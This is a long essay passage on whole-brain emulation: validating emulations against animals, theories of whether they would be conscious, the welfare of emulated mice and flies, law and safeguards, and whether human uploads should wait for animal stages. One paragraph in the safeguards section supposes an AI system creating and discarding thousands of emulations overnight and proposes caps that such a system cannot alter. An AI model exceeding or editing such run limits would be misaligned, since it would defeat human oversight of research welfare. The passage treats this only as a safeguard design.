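
### When the emulation can speak for itself

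Unlike a mouse, an emulated person could tell researchers that music sounds flat or that they can't remember their father's voice. One such complaint might reveal a fault that years of animal tests had missed.

If the emulation says that all is well, that is much weaker evidence. Its builders were trying to reproduce someone who would have said they felt like themselves, and a faulty copy may well say the same. Noticing a change also depends on memory. If the scan altered both a value and the memory of having held it, the emulation would have nothing to compare the new value with.

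Suppose that 99% of faithful emulations and 90% of faulty ones say that all is well. Researchers who start out thinking that an emulation is as likely to be faithful as faulty should be only 52% confident that it is faithful after it says that all is well. If it complains instead, they should be 91% confident that it is faulty.

An emulation's complaints can mislead too, since it might be grieving for its body. Psychologists can design questionnaires to detect exaggerated or inconsistent answers, but these won't detect sincere mistakes. Friends and relatives might notice changes that the emulation can't, though probably not a bias as small as the magistrate's.

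### Would the emulation be conscious?

Zanichelli and colleagues left consciousness out of their survey. Animal tests can compare an emulation with its source only on things researchers can measure in both, and nobody can measure the source's experience because, as Chalmers points out, there is no "consciousness meter". Even a complete physical description of a mouse wouldn't seem to tell us what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything at all.

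Even emulating a human wouldn't show whether the emulation is conscious. A faithful emulation of someone who says they are conscious will say so too, because it reproduces the processes that led the person to say it. If it would say this whether or not it had any experiences, the statement is no evidence either way.

Chalmers nevertheless thinks that a good enough emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Their consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have ended all experience, which he finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, people with half-artificial brains would have badly reduced experiences while "swearing that nothing has changed". He finds this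 implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain. On this view, consciousness depends on how the brain's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful human emulation would be conscious, and that a person could survive as one, much as people survive a coma.

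The weak point in Chalmers's argument is that the artificial parts guarantee that the person will report no change, so the reports can't show that their experience hasn't faded. The argument instead depends on how implausible it seems that someone could be so wrong about their own experience.

Others doubt that running a program could be enough for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to write good answers to Chinese messages, without understanding them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and many people think the same is true of experience. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, discuss a related objection, that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They reply that this assumes consciousness is like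 wetness. Consciousness might instead depend on how a system's internal causes are organised, though they don't claim to have proved this. If it does, a computer that really has the same organisation as a brain would be conscious, even if people call it a simulation.

Mandelbaum thinks a brain emulation may not be conscious. On the biological theory of consciousness, experience depends on the particular machinery of neurons, including the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. One argument for this theory comes from an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then points to, but only three or four in total if nobody points. They seem to experience more than they can report, which is a problem for theories that equate consciousness with information being available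 for report. Psychologists dispute this interpretation, and Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory is still a live possibility.

Supporters of integrated information theory have a different reason for doubt. They hold that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a 117-unit computer that always produces the same outputs as a much smaller system but has a different causal structure. According to the theory, the two therefore differ in consciousness. For the same reason, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) concludes that a digital computer could perform every function of a conscious human without experiencing anything like what we do. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory partly because they think an account of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it.

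According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the theory still allows a silicon brain to be conscious if its physical causal structure is very similar to a natural brain's. The choice of hardware could therefore matter more than the scan to whether an emulation is conscious.

How much animal tests reveal about consciousness depends on which of these views is right. If Chalmers is right, perturbation tests in mice are useful evidence because they help show whether a pipeline reproduces the brain's pattern of cause and effect. If integrated information theory is right, the same emulated mouse could get identical scores on every behavioural test when run on an ordinary computer and on a brain-like chip, but be conscious only on the chip.

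## Is it right to create and test emulated animals?

Researchers will have to decide how many living mice to use in making an emulated mouse, and how to treat the emulation, before anyone knows whether it is conscious. Scanning is certain to harm the living mice, because it kills them. Emulated mice may feel nothing, but if they can suffer, they could be harmed in far greater numbers, and the faulty early ones might suffer more than any living mouse.

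### The living animals

Scientists who experiment on animals generally follow the "3Rs", which *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) describes as replacement (preferring methods that don't use animals), reduction (getting comparable information from fewer animals), and refinement (causing less pain and giving the animals better lives).

No laboratory has published a protocol for emulating and testing a whole mouse, so any count of the animals needed is rough. Of the tests discussed so far, a blind matching test needs recordings from about 20 mice and scans of five, and a memory test needs scans of perhaps 16, including controls. To show that the pipeline fails on fewer than 5% of mice, researchers need 60 scans without a failure. If the scanned mice served in every test, the total would be 75 mice, with 60 scanned and 15 only recorded. Lowering the limit on failures to 1% would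 raise the total to about 315.

Breeding adds to the number of mice needed. Suppose researchers need 75 males with two engineered genes, and each pup has a 50% chance of inheriting each gene. Only one pup in eight would qualify, so they would have to breed about 600. Breeders can improve the odds by choosing the parents carefully, but laboratories often kill the animals they can't use. Developing the pipeline would take additional mice.

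If researchers anaesthetise a mouse before killing it, its death may be less painful than what they did to it earlier. They may have operated on its skull, held its head still under a microscope and given it electric shocks to create a memory. They could refine the memory test by teaching animals with food instead of shocks, then checking whether each emulation approaches the right odour. But reduction and refinement sometimes conflict, because recording each mouse on many more tasks means that researchers need fewer mice but makes each one's life harder.

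Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, put the general worry more bluntly, saying "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

### Treating an emulation like its source animal

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for treating the emulations themselves. People should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). For example, Sandberg wrote that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, then someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail acts on the same cruel impulse (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*).

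The principle is a precaution, so it doesn't require proof that software can feel. Sandberg expects people to keep disagreeing about this, with no easy way to settle it. Bostrom illustrates the case for caution with two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One hears what might be a knock from inside. The other replies that they should go ahead, since they can't be certain anyone is there. Most people would call that reckless, especially when checking would take so little effort.

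Sandberg allows exceptions. He told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that electrical activity nothing like the animal's would be evidence against an emulation being conscious. The equivalent of an epileptic seizure might be too, he said, but it would be closer to something worrying.

Each perturbation test that an emulated mouse passes weakens the case for treating it differently from a real mouse. Its builders can't easily claim high fidelity in their papers and then call the emulation "just a program" when asked about its welfare. Those positions are consistent only if the builders believe that consciousness depends on the hardware or on being alive.

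The principle also has a practical weakness, because it gives an emulation only as much protection as the animal gets. Researchers can do almost anything to a fly, so the principle would let them do the same to an emulated fly. And it offers little guidance on things that never happen to animals, such as waking up as one of a thousand copies.

### Could a builder switch off pain?

Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals "virtual painkillers" or leaving out their pain systems. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones, since a builder can omit the signals that correspond to pain.

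A builder could prevent pain at several points in the emulation. The easiest way is to avoid activating the sensory neurons that detect injury, because software supplies everything the emulation senses. But a fault deeper in the model might activate the pain circuits without any input, somewhat as people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. The builder might therefore need to silence neurons further along the pathway, and would have to know which ones make pain unpleasant.

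In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) argues that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, can experience states as bad, and can't recognize those states as products of its own modelling. Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. Virtual painkillers would only partly block the third, because pain is only one kind of bad experience. An emulated mouse that felt no pain might still be afraid, lonely or badly bored in an empty virtual box.

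Blocking pain also means that tests can miss errors in how pain is emulated. If a pipeline makes pain ten times too strong, researchers who always switch pain off in emulated mice might not find out until they emulate a person. They could reduce this risk by testing pain circuits in pieces, for example by comparing a model of part of the spinal cord with recordings from living tissue. A piece of spinal cord is much less likely to suffer than a whole animal.

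Savulescu, in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, assumes that an animal that can't feel pain would have a worse life overall, because it might injure itself or people might keep it in more crowded conditions. For an emulation, a virtual body mostly removes the danger of injury. The danger of worse treatment remains, because a laboratory may run harsher experiments on an emulation that it believes can't feel them.

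### Copies, speed and control

One scan can produce any number of subjects. Suppose researchers emulate 60 mice to test eight kinds of biological detail. A full test would require 256 versions of each mouse. Running each version ten times, for one simulated day each time, would add up to about 420 years of mouse life, or some 200 mouse lifetimes. Nearly all of that time would be in brains missing at least one of the eight kinds of detail.

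Running emulations faster than real time could make mistakes worse. Ars Technica mentions emulations that run a million times faster than human brains. At just 1,000 times normal speed, an emulated mouse left running over a 60-hour weekend would live through almost seven years, with nobody to notice if anything was wrong. Large, detailed brain models have often run much slower than real time, so this is a problem for the future.

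Faulty builds may also be in states that no living mouse could be in. A mouse with a severe brain defect usually dies, and a mouse in constant, extreme distress would neither eat nor breed. A program has no such limits and can stay in the same state for as long as the computer has power. Gizmodo reports an argument that the first conscious machines might resemble infants with severe cognitive impairments, experiencing their many defects and having no representatives on any ethics committee.

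Restoring an emulation from a back-up doesn't undo what has already happened to it. If a memory test involved pain and researchers reset the emulation before every choice, it would still have felt the pain each time, even though it wouldn't remember it.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is more concerned with the power builders would have. He borrows a definition under which someone is extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish, can get it from only one other party, and that party is free to withhold it. An emulated mouse would fit this definition better than almost any animal. Whoever ran the computer would control its food, companions, body and continued existence, and the mouse couldn't consent or leave.

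Laboratory mice can't consent either, but they can struggle, squeal or stop eating, and an attentive technician will notice. An emulated animal can show distress in these ways only if the interface between its brain and body carries the necessary signals. The interface for Eon's fly, for example, read only a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain. With an interface like that, an emulated mouse could be in severe pain while its body walked around calmly.

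Something comparable has happened to people. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast about Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors believed she was in a vegetative state and so didn't need pain relief. She was aware of what was happening and later wrote about it.

Savulescu proposes a "Reincarnation Test" for animal research, in which you choose the rules as if, after death, you might return either as a human who benefits from the research or as one of the animals. If emulations can feel, the 420 years of simulated mouse life change the odds considerably, so you would have to worry far more about the rules for copies than about the rules for the 60 living mice.

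### Do flies and worms feel anything?

Starting with worms and flies looks much safer if these animals feel nothing. Scientists disagree about whether they do, partly because they disagree about which brain structures produce experience. Birch told 80,000 Hours that under some theories experience requires the cortex, while under others older structures in the midbrain are enough for simple feelings. Insects have neither, but he said a region of the bee brain called the central complex works similarly to the vertebrate midbrain. Flies have a central complex too. Birch wouldn't give any current theory more than a 50% chance of being right.

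Other evidence comes from behaviour. In *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) checked insects against eight criteria, including whether they have neurons that detect injury, whether they tend their wounds, and whether they weigh harm against reward. Adult flies met six, which the team regarded as strong evidence of pain. Jovanoski and colleagues' flies had to weigh harm (shocks) against reward (sugar).

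Sceptics can reply that an engineer could build a robot that weighs damage against reward and feels nothing. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and argues that consciousness belongs to living systems rather than computation. If he is right, a real fly might feel pain, but an emulation of it on an ordinary computer would not.

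The evidence that worms are sentient is weaker. They retreat from harm and can learn to avoid a smell, but very simple circuits could do both. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, Birch calls the worm an "investigation priority", meaning scientists should look further into whether it is sentient. He doesn't consider it a "sentience candidate", a creature we have reason to think may be sentient.

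The same article says that Birch first saw sentient software as a real issue when he learned that someone had loaded a version of OpenWorm's model into a Lego robot, which then behaved something like a worm. As the digital sphinx showed, convincing movement is poor evidence of what is going on inside, but it is understandable that the robot made people think about whether software could be sentient.

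The question came up again in March 2026 with Eon's fly. Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon took the possibility seriously and was working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". He didn't say what the environment would contain. Eon deserves credit for raising the issue of welfare, but this fly is a weak candidate for concern. Its grooming movements were built into the body model, as the Carboncopies Foundation pointed out, so they aren't evidence that dust bothered it. The model also largely lacks internal states such as hunger and arousal, as Braathen notes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so it is hard to see what could matter to the fly.

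Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and machines, would probably still give such models a little weight. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), he argued that even simple programs that learn from reward and punishment have very small but nonzero ethical importance. Small chances can add up when models are easy to copy. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of feeling pain, a million copies carry the same expected harm as 100 animals that certainly feel it.

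The conclusion of this argument depends entirely on whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion, and nobody knows which it is. Birch asks for evidence before action. He imagines someone who claims that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays. No theory of sentience can completely rule this out, but there is no reason to believe it, so nobody should change their habits because of it.

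Where there is some evidence, Birch wants precautions in proportion to the risk. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, sets out his principles. He holds that we should avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether deliberately or recklessly. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible or if the precautions against it are less than proportionate. This approach would probably require strict protection for a faithful emulated mouse, some protection for a faithful emulated fly, and little beyond further study for Eon's fly.

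### Metzinger's proposed ban

Metzinger thinks case-by-case precautions are not enough. He wants a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so we can't calculate the risk. He considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. The ban could end early or continue after 2050, depending on what further research shows.

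*Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018) had already recommended a similar ban to the EU, warning of "cascades of copies". The EU's AI Act does not include one.

As Metzinger words it, the ban would probably cover emulated mice, because many people who want to build them believe a faithful emulation would be conscious. Whether it would cover worms depends on how small a risk counts. Metzinger also acknowledges a problem with his plan, which is that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to create it.

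*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposed moratorium unsound in its current form and argues that it rests on a category error. Chomanski objects on more practical grounds that an outright ban would give up the benefits of emulation and might push the work into black markets.

The fly projects suggest that he is right about small animals. Anyone can download a fly connectome, as the makers of the video-game flies did, so a ban on fly models would be almost impossible to enforce. A first mouse connectome, however, may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few organisations could produce one without a government noticing. A ban or a licence could therefore work for mice, at least until somebody publishes the data.

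### The case for going ahead

The main argument for emulated animals is that they could spare living ones. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, describes an emulation as "the ideal lab animal". After killing 75 mice, or even a few thousand, researchers might have a model that could be used instead of mice in many later brain experiments. The model wouldn't replace tests of how a drug affects the liver, but neuroscience alone uses many animals.

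The argument for replacing sentient animals with emulations works best for experiments that don't hurt. If an emulated mouse is good enough for studying chronic pain, that may be because it has chronic pain, and the researchers would then have replaced one suffering animal with another. They could still reduce the harm by running the experiment once and sharing the data, or by stopping each run as soon as they had their answer.

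Defenders can also point out that the early stages carry little risk. Sandberg told Ars Technica that he wasn't worried about any existing simulation, though he expected that to change within a few years. Many of the most useful tests are also painless, such as checking whether an emulated fly prefers to turn left or whether an emulated mouse remembers where it found food.

If researchers skipped animals, the first faulty emulations would be human. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". BioEdge quotes his warning that if it is wrong to switch such people off, there could be many emulated "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure.

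Unlike mice, people can agree to the procedure. Chomanski suggests they could also arrange protection for their emulated lives before the scan. But nobody can give properly informed consent to a state that no one has ever been in. Trying the method on mice first would at least give volunteers some idea of what might go wrong.

### What the law covers

In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, although scientists use these animals most. Laboratories that receive federal health funding must follow a separate policy that covers all living vertebrates, but a private company that emulated mice with its own money could fall outside both.

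British law is stricter. According to Bostrom, experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) need licences for the project, the people who do the work and the establishment where they do it. The expected benefits must be weighed against the harm in every project application. EU law covers the same groups, including fish larvae once they can feed themselves. Zebrafish reach that stage at about five days old, so the law would cover larvae of the ages used for the two zebrafish maps. Neither British nor EU law covers flies or worms.

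None of these laws covers software. An emulated mouse is not a living vertebrate, so a British researcher needs a licence to pinch a real mouse's tail but not a simulated one. The hobbyists who put a fly's connectome into Doom also needed no permission.

Legislators could extend animal welfare law to emulations, but Chomanski doubts that this would achieve much. The US Animal Welfare Act leaves out most laboratory mice, so it might well leave out emulated ones, and he cites scholars who say that the authorities under-enforce it even for the species it covers. His doubts are reasonable for the United States but less convincing as an argument against extending the British system, which at least makes researchers justify the harm before they begin.

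### Safeguards

Laboratories and funders could adopt safeguards without waiting for new laws.

| Safeguard | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical review | A committee approves each project before anyone runs a whole-brain emulation of a vertebrate | Committees have little experience of judging software |
| Limits on copies and running time | Each project gets a fixed allowance of simulated hours | Outsiders need reliable logs to check it |
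| Rules for pausing and deleting | Staff pause first, save the emulation's state, and delete only with approval | A saved state may contain distress that resumes on restarting |
| Automatic stopping | The run halts if brain activity becomes abnormal | Researchers may not recognise an unfamiliar kind of distress |
| Lawsuits by outsiders | People can sue on an emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages | Plaintiffs profit when abuse happens |

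Ethical review is the obvious first safeguard, because most universities already have committees for animal research. Chomanski found little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects well, so review shouldn't be the only safeguard. Committees would also need better guidance than the 3Rs alone. Savulescu discusses six principles by the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia, which add a duty to meet animals' basic needs and an upper limit on the harm that any research can justify. Their list of needs includes rest, room to move, and company for social species. An emulated mouse would therefore need simulated sleep, a decent virtual enclosure, and perhaps other emulated mice, which would also need protection.

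Chomanski prefers to protect humanlike emulations through competition. They could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or move to a country that treated them better. Emulated mice can't do either, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf. Liability insurers might then press builders to prevent abuse. But outsiders can sue only if they know what happens on a private company's computers, so builders would have to keep logs and let inspectors see them.

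Limits on running time would work best with short trial runs. Suppose a builder makes 500 versions of a mouse, and a fault puts 50 of them in distress. Running every version for a simulated day would cause 50 days of distress. If the builder first ran each version for one simulated minute and stopped the faulty ones, the total would be 50 minutes. This reduction depends on the trial run revealing the fault.

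Automatically stopping an emulation when its brain activity becomes abnormal could help to reveal suffering. Researchers could record living mice at rest, during mild stress and under painkillers, and use the recordings to set limits on activity in the emulation's pain and fear circuits. They should also stop any run in which the brain's overall activity leaves the range found in living mice, which would catch seizures and other states that nobody had thought to look for. Software bugs would trigger many false alarms, but these would waste only computing time. Experiments that deliberately go outside the normal range, such as silencing a large group of neurons, would need separate approval.

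Pausing is the safest first response to an alarm, since a paused emulation isn't undergoing anything. Deleting one is harder to judge. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including the suffering it may involve and the permanent end of experience. He considers it less serious for an emulation to restart from a back-up and lose a few hours, which he calls a partial death. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about his paper, lists deleting one copy while others keep running among the open questions.

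For mice, deleting a damaged copy is probably a smaller wrong than leaving it running. Savulescu argues that an early death matters more for animals with a stronger sense of themselves and their future, which would make the rule stricter for an emulated macaque. Paused emulations would be easy to store, since the saved states of 60 simple mouse emulations, at one to two terabytes each, would fit on a few shelves of ordinary drives. If somebody later learned how to repair a faulty one, they could do so before restarting it.

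All of these rules would have to cover automated work. An AI system that builds and discards thousands of emulated mice overnight could use up a year's allowance before any committee met. The limits on copies and running time should therefore be built into the software that starts each run, and the AI system should not be able to change them.

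## Should human emulation wait for the animals?

Researchers could treat the sequence of species in three ways. Under strict staging, nobody starts on a species until an emulation of the previous one has passed its tests. Under a parallel policy, some groups perfect emulations of small brains while others develop tools for mammals. Under a direct policy, researchers emulate a person as soon as they can scan a human brain, even if no animal emulation has passed.

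### Strict staging

Scanning a person's brain destroys it, so a flawed scan cannot be redone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that builders might discover only after scanning someone that they had missed an important molecule, or that swelling the tissue had distorted part of the brain. If they made the same mistake with a mouse, they could scan another mouse. The memo recommends scanning at least one complete mouse brain first, and suggests that cautious builders might also scan monkeys.

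Staging could also save money, because fly research could keep a mouse project from collecting the wrong data. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, questions such as how much models improve with more data "must be answered before scaling to mammalian brains".

Strict staging delays work that doesn't depend on the earlier species, such as building better microscopes for mapping the mouse brain. The American programme to map the mouse brain started in 2023 and aims to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If its funders had waited for a fly emulation to pass, and the first pass came in 2031, the mouse infrastructure would be ready in 2041, eight years later than planned.

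### Working in parallel

Zanichelli and colleagues want to avoid that delay. While some researchers work on small brains, others would make mammalian connectomes affordable, find ways to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and design computers that can store and move enough data. Small emulations would still guide and justify spending on mammals. A working fly emulation could show which molecules a mouse scan needs to label, and would give funders better evidence than a promising video.

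Funders lose that guidance if they pay for a whole mouse scan too early. According to the LessWrong memo, a finished mouse connectome is useful only if it happens to include the right molecular information. Microscopes and tracing software are safer investments because researchers will need them whichever molecules turn out to matter.

A sensible compromise is to develop tools for every species at once, but require emulations of one species to pass testing before anyone runs an emulation of the next. For humans, the rule should cover scanning too, because the scan destroys the brain.

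### Going straight to humans

Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, apparently a draft of the company's homepage from March 2026, describes the project as "an engineering sprint instead of a decades-long research program". The plan still puts mice before humans, but the first human uploads, for terminally ill patients and early adopters, would happen in "Year 2". Each would take four months and cost $7 million, and the price would fall to $100,000 by Year 6.

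The draft also reports that Eon was scanning one cubic millimetre of mouse brain a month, and that this rate was rising. At one cubic millimetre a month, a whole mouse brain would take more than 35 years. To scan a human brain in four months, Eon would have to work about 300,000 times faster, even if it scanned for the full four months.

Andregg argues for hurrying because superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is coming, and uploads could run fast enough to "keep up with AI". The memo estimates that a human emulation could run at up to about five times normal speed on 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. AI systems would do the same work far more cheaply. Eon's draft adds that a digital human is "aligned by definition", meaning it would have human values. That could be true of a faithful emulation, but according to the memo, a flawed one might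 be "effectively drunk or insane".

Consent is a better argument for the direct policy. Unlike a mouse, a terminally ill volunteer can agree to the risks and perhaps report afterwards what went wrong. Strict staging could use hundreds of mice to reduce a risk that an informed adult is willing to take.

However, without animal tests the volunteer would know little about those risks. If the emulation is so faulty that it is a different person, that person would also face the risks, without having agreed to them. And if the first human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, they would not save the patient.

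Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reports that the neuroscientist Karl Friston considers the human connectome too complex ever to simulate fully, partly because synaptic connections keep changing. If changing connections are the obstacle, attempts to emulate a mouse brain should run into it too, and they would cost much less.

### What would waiting cost?

About 60 million people die each year, so if emulation can save lives, a long delay could lead to many deaths. But very few people could benefit in the early years, because scanning a single human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, according to the memo. A two-year delay at that stage would affect only a handful of people. It would affect far more if it also postponed cheap emulation, which is another reason to keep developing the tools in the meantime.

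Some people could wait with their brains preserved. In an invented example, accidents and bankruptcies destroy 1% of stored brains each year, so 82% survive for 20 years. If a scan today had a 20% chance of producing a faithful emulation, and a scan in 20 years had a 60% chance, waiting would raise a stored person's overall chance from 20% to 49%. Scanning now would be better only if losses exceeded about 5% a year. With numbers like these, someone whose brain is already in stable storage may have little to gain from an early scan. For people who are dying now, good preservation would be more urgent than early emulation, though nobody knows whether preservation keeps everything an emulation needs.

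A cautious group might also lose customers and funding to a rival that skips stages. Governments could prevent this by requiring licences for human scans. These scans would be hard to hide. The memo estimates that completing one in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 people, or equivalent robots, just to process the tissue. But if only one country required a licence, the rival might move to another.

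Other AI will probably arrive before human emulation, whether or not researchers emulate animals first. The memo forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Without AGI, it puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and such forecasts generally refer to running a brain for a few seconds. If that is right, skipping the animals wouldn't produce emulations in time to help people manage the arrival of AGI. A commenter on the memo agreed that emulation was a bad investment for that purpose.

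*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't reach a full emulation without making partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Emulating animals first could leave such partial emulations in circulation for years before anyone emulated a human brain. But the memo estimates that the effect would be tiny, with $100 million of spending on emulation bringing AGI forward by about a day.

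### How much could AI shorten the stages?

The memo estimates that once AGI arrives, builders will need 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change, 2 to 4 months to validate the method in mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. Most of this work has to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The memo itself calls about six months very optimistic and more than a year more realistic. The author made these rough estimates with help from the AI system Claude.

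Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole pipeline, which has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones and requires practical skills that take people years to learn. But his forecast of a human emulation by the late 2040s doesn't assume AGI, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

| Step | How AI could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading | Do nearly all the work | Very little |
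| Scanning | Run more microscopes at once (about 64,000 for a three-month human scan) | Several weeks of chemical preparation |
| Learning how neurons change | Choose better experiments and replace some with simulations | One to three months to grow each batch of neurons |
| Testing memory and ageing | Plan the tests and analyse the results | Waiting for the animals to live and learn |

By the memo's figures, skipping the mouse would save only two to four months, which is a poor reason to risk a person's brain. A thorough mouse stage would take longer, because AI can't make a mouse live faster. To test a year of learning, researchers could run an emulated mouse at five times normal speed and finish in about ten weeks, but the living mice they compare it with would need the full year.

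Researchers could save some of that time by recording a colony of mice from birth while others are still building the scanners. They would then have two-year-old animals with known histories ready when needed. An early start would be even more useful with marmosets, which can live for more than a decade.

### When a pass becomes permission

Animal tests could increase the total harm from human emulation if people treat passing them as permission for something the tests didn't cover. Suppose that success in mice raises the chance that a pipeline works on humans from 20% to 45%, as in the earlier example. If 100 people would have volunteered before the mouse tests, the expected number of faulty emulations was 80. If the good news attracts 10,000 volunteers, the expected number rises to 5,500, even though each volunteer faces a lower risk.

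Publicity can make this worse by leaving out a test's limits. Eon Systems' draft homepage says the fly's behaviours emerge from the connectome alone, with "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning", and that the same pipeline will scale to mice and then humans. But Eon acknowledged the hand-chosen links and trained walking controllers in its technical post. A patient who read only the homepage could easily think Eon had tested much more than it had.

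Species names can mislead in the same way. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts that the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha claimed a simulation of a mouse brain in 2007 and announced one of a cat brain in 2009. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain Project, responded with an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer. The animals' names described the models' size, and neither model copied the wiring of an actual mouse or cat. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for careful definitions and success criteria suited to each goal.

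A company might also pass the tests with one version and sell another. Linssen and Koene expect providers to compete on price as well as fidelity, and warn that only wealthy people may be able to afford the best emulations. According to the memo, builders could cut costs by deleting the weakest 50% to 90% of synapses, but nobody has validated this for detailed brain models. A pass should therefore apply only to the exact version tested, and the certificate should list what the tests left out.

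### An illustrative set of conditions

The conditions below are illustrative, and no organisation has adopted them. Builders would have to meet them on sealed tests with a frozen pipeline.

| Move | Conditions | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|
| Worm to fly | The emulation predicts how neurons in new worms respond to stimulation about as well as data from other worms do. It follows a smell with the real wiring but not with shuffled wiring. | Running whole-fly emulations |
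| Fly to mouse | Judges match at least 3 of 5 emulations to their source flies and identify at least 9 of 12 odour memories. The emulations learn new odours at a normal rate. The method also predicts a zebrafish larva's brain activity from its scan and recordings of 1% of its neurons. | Running whole-mouse emulations, within welfare limits |
| Mouse to human | Sixty emulated mice pass without a serious failure, including old mice and mice whose preservation started late. The emulations keep memories several months old. The pipeline works on a marmoset at the first attempt and predicts how neurons in human tissue fire. | Scanning one volunteer, with a short first run |

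The zebrafish is in the second row because researchers emulating a mouse would have to infer most of its neurons' activity from structure, and flies alone are a poor test of such inference. People who object to using marmosets could ask for more tests on human tissue instead, but those would provide weaker evidence about whole primate brains.

A good pipeline will sometimes fail by chance if it has to pass several tests. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it has a 77% chance of meeting them all. Allowing a second attempt, with fresh animals, would raise that to 95%. If a bad pipeline had a 1% chance of passing by luck, the second attempt would raise that to about 2%, which seems acceptable.

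Builders shouldn't judge their own emulations. An independent panel could do it, with its own budget and control of the sealed recordings. Its members could include statisticians, animal welfare specialists and biologists who study the living animals. AI systems could help with scoring, but people should choose the animals and make the final decision. A medical regulator should also have to agree to the move to humans, because somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a patient.

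After a first failure, the builder should not move to the next species, but can still improve microscopes and software. The panel should publish the result, and the builder should look for the cause before trying again. After a second failure, the builder should go back to the previous species, because the tests on that species may have missed the same fault. For example, if emulated mice fail because they lack peptide signals, the fly tests need to detect missing peptide signals too.

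If the first human emulation shows a serious fault or reports severe distress, staff should pause it, and nobody should scan another person until researchers understand the cause. They could try to reproduce the fault in an animal or in human tissue. If the emulation can no longer find words, neither will be much help, and the panel may have to end human trials without knowing what went wrong.
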